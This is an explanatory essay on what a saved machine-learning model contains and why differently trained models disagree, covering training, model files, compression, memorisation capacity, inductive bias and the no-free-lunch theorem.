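# What a trained model contains, and why differently trained models disagree

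## What training leaves behind in a saved model

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose output depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has worked out from data. A classifier takes in a description of a case, such as an insurance claim, and returns a label or a probability for each possible label. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot uses a language model to write its answers one token at a time. A simple classifier may have a handful of parameters, while a language model has billions. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the developer stores them with the settings and preprocessing needed to run the model. This package, the saved model, is usually all that a user receives.

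A saved model does not contain its training data in their original form. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares a language model to a JPEG photograph, which is smaller than the raw image because the format permanently discards detail. Training reduces trillions of tokens to billions of weights, so most of the wording is lost. The comparison is good, except that JPEG's engineers decided what to drop by studying the human eye, whereas nobody goes through a language model's training text deciding which facts to keep. What survives depends on the data, the model's design and how training runs, so two developers who make these choices differently can end up with models that give different answers to the same question.

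### How training sets the parameters

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 50 heads and 50 tails. The simplest model of this coin has one parameter, *p*, the probability of heads, and training might start it at an arbitrary 0.7. Each toss is one example, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.7. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is then 0.36 for each head and 1.20 for each tail, which averages 0.78 over the 100 tosses.

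The program then adjusts the parameter. At *p* = 0.7 the average loss rises by about 0.95 for each unit of increase in *p*, so lowering *p* reduces the loss. The program multiplies this slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *p*. With a learning rate of 0.1, *p* moves to 0.605 and the loss falls to 0.716. A second round takes *p* to 0.561 and the loss to 0.701. The steps shrink as *p* nears 0.5, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.693. Training ends according to a stopping rule, such as after a set number of rounds or once the loss stops improving, and the developer saves the final value of *p*.

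Large models go through the same loop. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released along with their data and training code. The smaller model's first training stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, so its parameters were adjusted roughly 1.5 million times. The team planned a schedule of the same length for the larger model but chose to stop at 5.5 trillion tokens.

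A neural network normally starts from random parameters and meets its examples in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these random choices so that a developer can repeat them. For the coin, the starting value hardly matters, since any sensible one leads to 0.5. With billions of parameters, many settings fit the data about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training reaches. Some models start from an older model's weights instead. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was initialised with the compatible part of an older model's weights, then trained on about 12 trillion further tokens. Its developers merged four intermediate versions into the final pretrained model. The training pipeline is the usual name for everything that turns data into a saved model (data selection, architecture, objective, optimiser, seed, stopping rule).

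A low loss on the training data is weak evidence of quality, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Developers therefore keep some examples from the same source out of training and test on those. If a classifier trains on 800 labelled claims and gets 180 of another 200 right, its held-out accuracy is 90%. This figure becomes less trustworthy once developers have used the held-out examples to choose between versions of the model, because the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck. Ettinger and colleagues guarded against a similar problem with public benchmarks by leaving four unused until the Olmo 3 base models were ready for release.

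### Pretraining and post-training

A language model goes through the training loop in several phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes each phase as having its own data and objective and starting with the parameters left by the earlier phases. Pretraining comes first and uses a huge, varied body of text. Post-training follows, using far less data to tune the model on instructions, preferences or rewards. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between the two, with a larger share of code, mathematics and sample instructions than pretraining.

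For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, midtraining added 100 billion tokens and a further stage on long documents added 50 billion, so pretraining supplied over 97% of the base model's tokens. Post-training then had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written examples of good answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, and the adjustment makes the better one more probable and the worse one less. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to problems, a checker scores them, and the adjustment favours the kind of answer that scored well. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report that everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

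Conklin describes a post-trained model as having the "same weights, different geometry". The number and layout of the weights do stay the same, but their values change. Ai2 post-trained one base model into two versions, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that replies directly. The two versions share all their pretraining data but behave differently, so pretraining data alone does not determine how a model will answer.

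### What the files contain

PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, stores a model's parameters in a table that maps each layer to its numbers. According to its guide to running saved models, PyTorch users really need to save only these learned parameters. That is true if they already have the code that defines the network. Someone who downloads a stranger's model needs a little more, and PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct Files* shows how little. It lists the contents of a small language model from Meta, and the files that matter for running the model are these:

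| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 2.3 GB | the parameters |
| tokenizer.json | 8.7 MB | the rules for cutting text into numbered tokens |
| config.json | 871 bytes | the architecture settings |
| generation_config.json | 189 bytes | default settings for choosing tokens |

The rest of the listing is a licence, a usage policy, a readme and some smaller tokeniser and settings files. There is no data file. Whitney (2026), in *Doc 19 Unused Exam Questions*, a set of university course notes, describes the same division for Llama 2, with one file for the parameters, one for the architecture and one for the defaults.

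The architecture settings specify how the program should arrange the numbers. One such file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, names a Qwen2 design and gives a hidden size of 3,584, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The model also needs the tokeniser it was trained with, because its parameters only work with that numbering of tokens. Another tokeniser would turn the same text into different numbers, and the output would be gibberish.

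The sampling defaults are stored in a tiny file, but differences in these settings can make identical parameters produce noticeably different text. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the program draws from these probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, it first squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rounding, so the most probable token comes up more often. The top-k setting removes all but the *k* most probable tokens before the draw. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a default temperature of 1.0 and a top-k of 50, which apply unless the model's own file sets other values.

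A saved classifier also has to include its preprocessing steps, which might rescale an income or turn a postcode into a region. It also has a decision threshold, the probability above which the program outputs "yes". *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the popular classifier library scikit-learn, compares two versions of a classifier for an insurance company that return the same probabilities. One uses the standard threshold of 0.5, and the other uses a threshold of about 0.02 that suits the company's costs. A case with a probability of 0.10 gets a "no" from the first and a "yes" from the second. When two classifiers disagree, it therefore makes sense to check their thresholds before suspecting their parameters.

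Even a complete package depends on the software used to load it. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* warns that the library does not support loading a model trained with a different version of scikit-learn. The file may still load, but the model may then give different results or crash.

### What the files leave out

The biggest omission from a saved model is the training data, along with any record of where the data came from and when they end. The developer may publish these facts separately. For example, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* gives a cutoff of December 2024, but someone who received only the parameters would have to guess the date from the model's answers.

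Most developers publish much less than Ai2. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents behind 41 releases, from 17 families of language model, against 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining details. For 27 of the releases, the developer had published the weights but little of the development material. The documents for 23 of these 27 gave the amount of data. Only five met the criterion for explaining how the developer had acquired it, and none met the criteria for the mix of subject areas or for access to the training code. From one release to the next within a family, the disclosure score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. The first Llama report listed the model's data sources and the share of each, but no later Llama report in the audit has an equivalent list.

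These counts need some care because the sample was selected, ChatGPT did the first round of coding (both authors then checked it), and a release can fail a criterion even if it includes partial information. Still, none of the 41 releases met the criterion on overlap between training data and test data. Some developers do report overlap for particular benchmarks, but an outsider looking at a high score generally has no complete account of which test questions were already in the training text.

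A few developers release nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with its training datasets, its code and saved versions from successive stages of post-training, so that others can retrace the process. Even when the data is released, though, readers still need a description of it. Of the 14 releases that Islam and Zaman class as open source or reproducible, only three met the criterion for stating the mix of subject areas.

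The parameters also hold no record of the alternatives a developer tried and dropped. Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates and picked from the results. The tokeniser file on the page for Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct* has the upload note "checkpoint from step 450", and a different step would have given different parameters. A package built only for running the model also lacks what its developer would need to resume training where it stopped. For that, PyTorch advises also saving the optimiser's internal state, and perhaps the point reached in the data and the latest loss.

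These gaps are easy to prevent for an ordinary classifier. The scikit-learn documentation recommends storing the following with the model: a reference to an unchanging copy of the training data, the source code, the software versions, and the cross-validation score (an average over several rounds, each tested on a different held-out part of the data). With these, a later user can rebuild a similar model and check that its score falls in the same range. The user also needs them to tell whether a surprising answer comes from the data, the code or a change of software.

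### What happens when the model runs

Running a language model is simpler than training it. The tokeniser turns the prompt into numbers, and the program combines these with the parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A short script from Ai2 does this by loading the 7-billion-parameter model, giving it the prompt "Language modeling is" and asking for up to 100 new tokens. The program doesn't calculate a loss or adjust the parameters, so they stay the same.

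A saved model's output can still change a great deal, because it depends partly on the prompt. Suppose a user asks this model who won an election in 2025, after its training cutoff. The training text cannot contain the result. If the user pastes a news report above the question, the model becomes far more likely to name the winner. If the user removes the report and asks again, that probability returns to what it was. A search tool works the same way, by adding the documents it fetches to the input. A fair comparison of two saved models therefore has to give both the same text, since any difference in their answers may otherwise come from the documents.

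### Two models of the same hundred tosses

The coin's 50 heads and 50 tails came in alternating blocks of ten, starting with heads and ending with tails. The one-parameter model did not capture this pattern. What should a model predict for toss 101?

The first model assumes that tosses are independent. The order therefore carries no information, so the model keeps only the share of heads and gives heads a probability of 0.5. About 10<sup>29</sup> different sequences of 100 tosses contain exactly 50 heads, and each would have produced the same saved model.

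In a second model, each toss depends on the one before, and the single parameter is the rate at which a result repeats. A hundred tosses make 99 neighbouring pairs. The result changes at the nine boundaries between blocks and repeats in the other 90 pairs, so the rate is 90/99, or about 0.91. The last toss was tails, so this model gives tails a probability of 0.91 on the next toss and heads 0.09.

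Both models summarize the same data correctly, but they disagree because their assumptions determine in advance what training can discard. The first model discards the order of the tosses, while the second keeps some information about the order but discards the lengths of the blocks, since any ten alternating blocks that add up to 100 tosses would also give 90 repeats out of 99. A third model that tracked the length of each run would have recorded that all nine earlier runs ended at exactly ten tosses. Because the current run of tails has just reached ten, this model would predict heads, whereas the second model gives tails a probability of 0.91. A user who received only 0.5 or only 0.91 could not work out that the tosses came in blocks of ten.

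## Measuring how much of its data a model keeps

We can compare the two coin models by using each to encode the hundred tosses and counting the bits (zeros and ones) in the result. An outcome to which a model gave probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so an outcome with probability 0.5 takes one bit, one with probability 0.25 takes two, and a certain outcome takes none. The sum over all the outcomes is the code length of the data under that model, and better predictions make it shorter.

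The model of independent tosses gives every toss a probability of 0.5, so its code length is 100 bits, the same as writing 1 for each head and 0 for each tail. The model that tracks repeats needs one bit for the first toss, because there is no earlier toss to predict it from. Each of the 90 repeats has a probability of 90/99 and takes 0.14 bits, or 12.4 bits in all. Each of the nine changes has a probability of 9/99 and takes 3.46 bits, or 31.1 in all. The total is about 44.5 bits, and the nine changes, which the model predicted badly, account for 70% of it.

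Files contain whole bits, so a single toss can't be stored separately in 0.14 bits. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, instead encodes the whole sequence as a single number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first toss. That toss was heads, so the encoder keeps the half for heads, from 0 to 0.5. Under the repeat model, a second head has a probability of 0.91, so the encoder keeps the lowest 91% of that half, from 0 to about 0.455. After 100 tosses, the width of the remaining interval is the product of all the probabilities, or 2<sup>−44.5</sup>, and the encoder writes down a binary number inside it. This takes at most two bits more than the code length, however long the sequence. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and checks which part the number falls into each time to recover every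 toss.

Training already shortens this code. The coin's loss used natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. At the starting value of *p* = 0.7, the tosses would have taken 112.6 bits to encode, and training reduced that to 100. Language-model developers minimise the same loss, so they are in effect training for maximum compression, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Conversely, an ordinary file compressor can be used as a predictor by checking which next symbol adds least to the compressed file.

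### Charging for the model

The 44.5 bits don't include the bits needed to tell the receiver what the model is. The number of repeats could be anything from 0 to 99, so stating it takes log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits, which brings the total for the repeat model to about 51 bits. For the independent model, the sender has to state the number of heads, which brings the total to about 107 bits. The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the model with the smallest total, counting the bits for both the parameters and the data encoded using them.

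This principle guards against a model that simply stores the answers. A model with one parameter per toss would predict all 100 perfectly and need no extra bits for the data, but its parameters would take 100 bits. A model in which every run lasts exactly ten tosses needs less than eight bits in total, 6.6 for the number ten and one for the first toss. A short total doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue. If toss 101 were another tail, a model that had given it a probability of zero would have an infinite code length.

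The total also depends on how the sender and receiver have agreed to describe models. Specifying one of three known rules takes only 1.6 bits, but more bits are needed if the sender picked the rule from millions of candidates after looking at the tosses.

Another method, prequential coding, avoids sending the parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and update it in the same way after each toss. Suppose they estimate the chance of a repeat as (repeats so far + 1) / (pairs so far + 2). The hundred tosses then take 48.3 bits, slightly more than 44.5 because the early predictions are poor. For a neural network, the receiver would need the training program rather than the finished parameters, but would have to repeat all the training.

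These charges matter a great deal for large models. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. According to their abstract, Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. The paper's results table gives Chinchilla 48.0% and 21.0%, which are still lower than the PNG and FLAC figures.

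None of these figures includes the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so the model and the compressed gigabyte together are about 140 times the size of the original data. On the Wikipedia text, a network with 3.2 million parameters had the best total, with the model and compressed data together taking up 17.7% of the original size, against 23.0% for the best conventional compressor. The same network more than doubled the size of the images because, after training on Wikipedia, it assigned very low probabilities to ordinary pixel patterns.

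Chinchilla's results show how well it predicts, but they are weak evidence of how much of its training text it kept. It had probably never trained on the image patches, and it compressed them by using patterns in the part of each patch it had already processed.

### Separating memory from general patterns

Suppose a model's training text includes the value of 2<sup>100</sup>, and the model later outputs all 31 digits correctly. It may have stored the number or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information about a particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the dataset.

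To separate memorisation from the general pattern, the method uses a second model as a reference for that pattern. It compares the code length of a passage under the reference model with the code length under an encoder that uses whichever of the two models gives the passage the higher probability. The difference is the amount memorised. If a passage takes 200 bits under the reference and 150 under the model being studied, that model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the passage takes 210 bits under the model being studied, the encoder uses the reference and the result is zero.

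Anyone who can get token probabilities from two models can do the same calculation, but the result depends on which model is used as the reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a model trained on a much larger collection that included the studied model's training data. Such a reference may also have memorised part of the passage, in which case the difference understates how much the studied model has memorised.

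Random strings avoid this problem because they have no general pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and any reduction in code length must come from memorisation. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these strings. The total memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. They took this plateau as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings.

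The models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The training program stored each parameter in 16 bits, so less than a quarter of that space held retrievable information about the strings. Switching to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is an average of about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its raw size, which is roughly 2.7 bits per token if a token averages four bytes. At that rate, the model has room for less than a thousandth of the information that remains after good prediction. The estimate assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from networks of up to 20 million parameters,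 holds for a network 400 times larger.

Training may not spread the model's capacity evenly across documents, though. At 2.7 bits per token, a 1,000-token article takes up 2,700 bits, so this model could in principle store about 10 million articles word for word and no specific details from the rest. A model that keeps little of its data on average may therefore still contain a particular document, especially one that appears many times in the training text.

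Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their web text before running their tests. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very few passages could complete all of them. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for unseen passages, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of memory. The researchers also predict from their results that, above about 100 training tokens per parameter, a model's loss on an average passage can't be used to tell whether the passage was in its training data. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example is well above that, at 1,875 tokens per parameter.

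### Why the capacity estimates differ

Other experiments have found lower capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They used invented facts in a fixed form, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) obtained 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825.

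| Experiment | What the model had to learn | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | strings of 64 random tokens | savings on every token | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented facts | the content of the facts | about 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random strings, using an adapter | savings below 704 bits per string | at least 2.00 |
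| Song and Ye | a random label for each random four-token input | savings on the label | about 0.8 |

Repetition accounts for some of the difference. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the 2-bit figure for facts applies when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and drops to 1 bit with 100 appearances. A developer who wants a model to retain a fact therefore has to consider both the model's size and how often the fact appears in the training text.

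Song and Ye's experiment differed from Morris and colleagues' in several ways. Song and Ye's models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The score counted only one label per example, although the model also had to tell the four-token inputs apart. During training, they switched off random parts of the network (dropout) and pulled the parameters towards zero (weight decay), both of which discourage memorisation. They did not measure how much each choice lowered the result, so 0.785 is best read as the capacity of their models under their training settings.

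The adapter study shows that a measure can miss what a model has learned. Before any extra training, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random string that contains only 704, because its parameters suit ordinary text and it gave random tokens very low probabilities. Training an adapter on the largest set of random strings reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen random strings. The adapter had learned what random strings are like in general, but the memorisation score was zero because no training string fell below 704 bits.

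For the 8-billion-parameter model, these estimates imply a capacity of 0.8 to 3.6 GB. The amount of arbitrary facts it actually stores may be much smaller. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude below the parameter count, mainly because structured knowledge leaves little room for them. The argument is theoretical, and the random-string experiments can't test it because their data contained no structure.

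### Whether memorising comes first

Morris and colleagues conclude that a model memorises until its capacity is full and only then begins to generalise. In their experiments, performance on unseen text started to improve once the training set held more information than the model could store. They suggest that a full model has to use the same parameters for several passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns.

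*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) found the opposite order. The paper uses an invented language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth at the beginning or the end. A model that gives all 60 words the same probability at every position needs 35.44 bits per sentence. A model that has learned the grammar, but not which sentences were in the training data, needs 20.93 bits, because the grammar allows two million equally likely sentences. If a model encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.93 bits, the saving must come from memorising particular sentences.

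Early in training, the code lengths for training sentences and unseen sentences both fell towards 20.93. Later, in the two larger models, the code length fell below 20.93 for training sentences and rose for unseen ones. In the smallest model, both stayed close to 20.93.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models over time. A large model might learn the grammar of a small dataset first and still end up memorising it. Wang and colleagues also trained tiny models for a million steps on a small invented language. Large language models often see most of their training text only once, so the late phase of heavy memorisation may be much weaker in them.

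Song and Ye's main experiment gives another reason to doubt that memorisation has to come first. They trained models on half of a table for division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime, and tested them on the other half. Some models were large enough, by estimated capacity, to memorise the training half, yet they learned to answer the unseen half without delay. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye's explanation is that both processes speed up in larger models, but memorising speeds up more and eventually becomes the faster of the two. They used the model size at which memorising and generalising take equally long to predict the size at which grokking begins. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predicted size was typically about 48% too high.

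For several primes, the smallest models that learned both halves had slightly fewer parameters than they would need to memorise the training half, by the 0.785 estimate. They had apparently learned a rule that takes less space than the table, which minimum description length would also favour. A user therefore cannot tell from a model's size alone whether it has memorised its data.

### What survives inside the model

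Capacity figures don't show which features of a text a model keeps. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studies this using a model's representations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The paper measures mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in encoding another. A representation's complexity is its mutual information with the preceding text, and its expressivity is its mutual information with the text that follows.

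The theory behind this is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. It defines the best representation as the one that minimises complexity minus β times expressivity, where β sets how many bits of complexity each bit of expressivity justifies. If the repeat model is right about the coin, only the last toss helps to predict the next. Keeping that toss alone gives a complexity of one bit and an expressivity of 0.56 bits, because it lowers the average number of bits needed to encode the next toss from 1 to 0.44. Keeping the other 99 tosses would add complexity but no expressivity.

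Conklin and colleagues divide expressivity by complexity and call the ratio optimality, with 1 as the upper bound. This bound is loose, since the representation in the coin example scores 0.56 even though it has no irrelevant information left to remove. They use the simple bound because they could not calculate the exact one for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A representation with a true score near 1 has little left to discard, but a lower score does not prove that a representation contains useless information.

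Applied to saved versions of OLMo2 7B, a forerunner of the Olmo 3 models, the measure shows two phases of pretraining. Expressivity rose at first. Then, as the loss began to level off, complexity fell and the model moved towards the bound. This slow compression took up most of pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same course. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

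Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because Pythia 1.4B, a model from another family, compressed better than OLMo2 1B after training on about 7.5% as much text. Pythia 6.9B was still expanding its representations late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the amount of data relative to model size matters, so a small model may have too much to compress and a large one may stop training too soon.

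They also compared 47 models from six families on six benchmarks. Optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance, compared with −0.38 for complexity alone and 0.08 for expressivity alone. Optimality therefore explains only about 27% of the variation in the rankings (0.52 squared). Models from one family also tend to share data and design, so the 47 are not fully independent. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, the correlation was only 0.07, so a buyer could not use this score in place of benchmark tests.

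The estimates are coarse. The estimator treats each representation as an arrow, ignores its length and compares its direction with 100 random reference directions. It is reliable for up to three tokens of context, but the texts in the study ran to 512 tokens. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their measure allows comparisons on the same sample of text, not that it captures the true information content. Halving the number of reference directions changed the values, but the two phases still appeared, as they did with two other collections of text.

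The idea that networks first fit and then compress was already controversial. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed it in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported it in 2017 in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. As Conklin and colleagues recount, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that the compression phase can result from the choice of non-linearity, the function a network applies to the output of each unit. That year, Goldfeld and colleagues also found that a network can generalise without compressing.

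*Learning is Forgetting* extends the observation to large language models but doesn't settle either objection. Its estimator is a smoother version of the binning used in earlier studies, so some of the apparent compression could still come from how the numbers cluster. A correlation across finished models also cannot show that compression caused some of them to perform better.

### The blurry JPEG

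In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. In his reply, *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Kyunghyun Cho agrees that JPEG and language models are both lossy compression. JPEG turns many slightly different originals into the same image, so there are fewer distinct images to describe. Language-model training replaces a huge collection of text with a more compact set of probabilities. In both cases the compressed version gives some probability to things that were not in the original.

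Cho disputes that this mismatch is a fault. It leaves unwanted marks in a photograph, but it allows a language model to produce sensible sentences that nobody has written before. A perfect copy of the training text would be useless for a new question. The mismatch can also produce false statements, and the compression argument gives no way to distinguish them from the useful ones.

The amount of compression is also very different. Conklin gives the example of a 25-megabyte photograph saved as a 3-megabyte JPEG, which is about eight times smaller. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of training data take up about 60 TB. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, which is 3,750 times smaller. To match that, the photograph would have to shrink to less than 7 kilobytes.

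The word "blurry" is also misleading, because a JPEG keeps a degraded version of every part of the picture, while the model has far too little memory for even a faint copy of each article. At 0.002 bits per token, it has on average two bits for a 1,000-token article, enough to pick it out from a group of four. The model may keep a much-repeated article word for word, but it keeps little of an ordinary one beyond what that article has in common with many others.

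## Finding the assumptions that fill the gaps in the data

A model can reproduce little of its training text word for word, so most of its answers have to come from general patterns. The data alone never determine how a pattern extends to a new input. For example, suppose an insurer records three yes/no facts about each claim: whether the policy is new, whether the police report is missing and whether the amount is large. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no gives eight possible claims, from 000 to 111. Investigators have labeled five of these as suspicious or not suspicious. The table shows their decisions and two rules that agree with all five.

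| Claim | Investigators' answer | "The policy is new" | "At least two warning signs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no |
| 010 | no | no | no |
| 101 | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | unknown | yes | no |
| 011 | unknown | no | yes |
| 111 | unknown | yes | yes |

A rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight claims, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. The five known answers eliminate all but 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight. Four of these eight assign yes to claim 100 and four assign no, and the split is the same for 011 and 111. Labelling two more claims would leave two rules, which would give different answers for the last claim.

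Real data leave far more cases undecided. Thirty yes/no facts about a claim can combine in more than a billion ways, so a million labelled claims would cover at most 0.1% of the combinations.

### Bias and the problem of induction

To give an answer for claim 100, a learner needs some reason to prefer one of the eight rules, and the data can't supply it because all eight fit. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) called any basis for choosing between generalisations, other than their consistency with the training examples, a bias. The usual term today is inductive bias, which is unrelated to prejudice. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits Mitchell with proving that a learner without bias can't do better than memorisation. In the insurance example, such a learner would have to keep all eight rules, which would split evenly on every new claim.

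A bias can be hard or soft. A hard bias excludes some rules completely. Suppose the insurer's classifier gives each warning sign a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. Only five of the eight rules can take this form, and four of those five give a yes to claim 111, which breaks the tie without any further data. If the true rule is one of the other three, this classifier can never learn it. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) describes this difficulty for learners that express their rules in a fixed language. A soft bias leaves every rule available but favours some of them, so enough data can overturn it.

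The philosopher David Hume raised the underlying problem in 1739. In his example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so in the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, this expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove that assumption, because a poisonous loaf involves no contradiction, and experience can't prove it without already assuming that the future will be like the past.

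Probability theory makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it. The formula used to estimate the coin's chance of a repeat, (repeats + 1) / (pairs + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession from 1814. It follows from assuming that every repeat rate is equally likely at the start and that only the number of repeats matters, not their order.

Hume's principle also doesn't specify which resemblance should continue. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the late 1940s to show this. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility*, an object is grue if someone observes it before 2010 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined by the end of 2009 was both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2011 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

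Whether a colour word's definition needs a date depends on which words the language starts with. If a language starts with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, then "green" needs a date, because it means grue if observed before 2010 and bleen otherwise. The date alone therefore doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. The eight rules raise the same difficulty, because someone has to choose which descriptions of a claim count as natural.

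### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert formalized this kind of doubt in a theorem. He proved that, for any training set, any two learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside that set, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling those inputs. For yes/no answers scored only as right or wrong, both averages are 50%. With other ways of scoring errors, the two averages can differ.

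In the insurance example, the average is taken over the eight remaining rules. If the classifier uses "the policy is new", all three of its new answers are correct under one rule, two are correct under three rules, one is correct under another three, and none is correct under the last. The average is 1.5 correct answers out of 3. Any other set of three answers has the same average, even if every answer is reversed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case with bowls of oatmeal, which have a temperature, a colour and a smell and may or may not be tasty.

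The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between models. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares choosing the algorithm with the best cross-validation score to "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one with the worst. Under the equal-weight average, the two methods perform equally well on inputs outside the data. Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, but argues that preferring cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

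Most critics object to the equal weights. If every labelling of the unseen claims is equally likely, the known answers carry no information about the unknown ones, so the average describes a world in which learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are very different. The chance that some program at least 21 bits shorter can produce a long, randomly drawn string of bits is less than one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables and images, then used the networks to compress the labels. Even after counting the bits for the network and the decoder, most sets of labels shrank well below their original size, which would almost never happen with random labels.

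Patterns in the data are not enough, since a learner could favour the wrong ones. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested which patterns networks prefer. They laid out tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as pictures and gave them to small networks designed for images. The networks still predicted well, even though neighbouring "pixels" had no special relation. In another experiment, GPT-3, an older language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. GPT-2 models with random parameters also tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences, so part of this preference for simplicity exists before training.

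This is good evidence that networks suit many of the problems people give them. It doesn't answer Hume, because it comes from datasets that already exist, and people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. It doesn't refute Wolpert's mathematics either. Writing about search algorithms, he notes that giving problems unequal weights doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm, since the weights might favour its rival. He treats a preference for short programs as one more assumption about which problems are likely. Goldblum and colleagues accept that biases matter but think the theorem should play no part in choosing a model.

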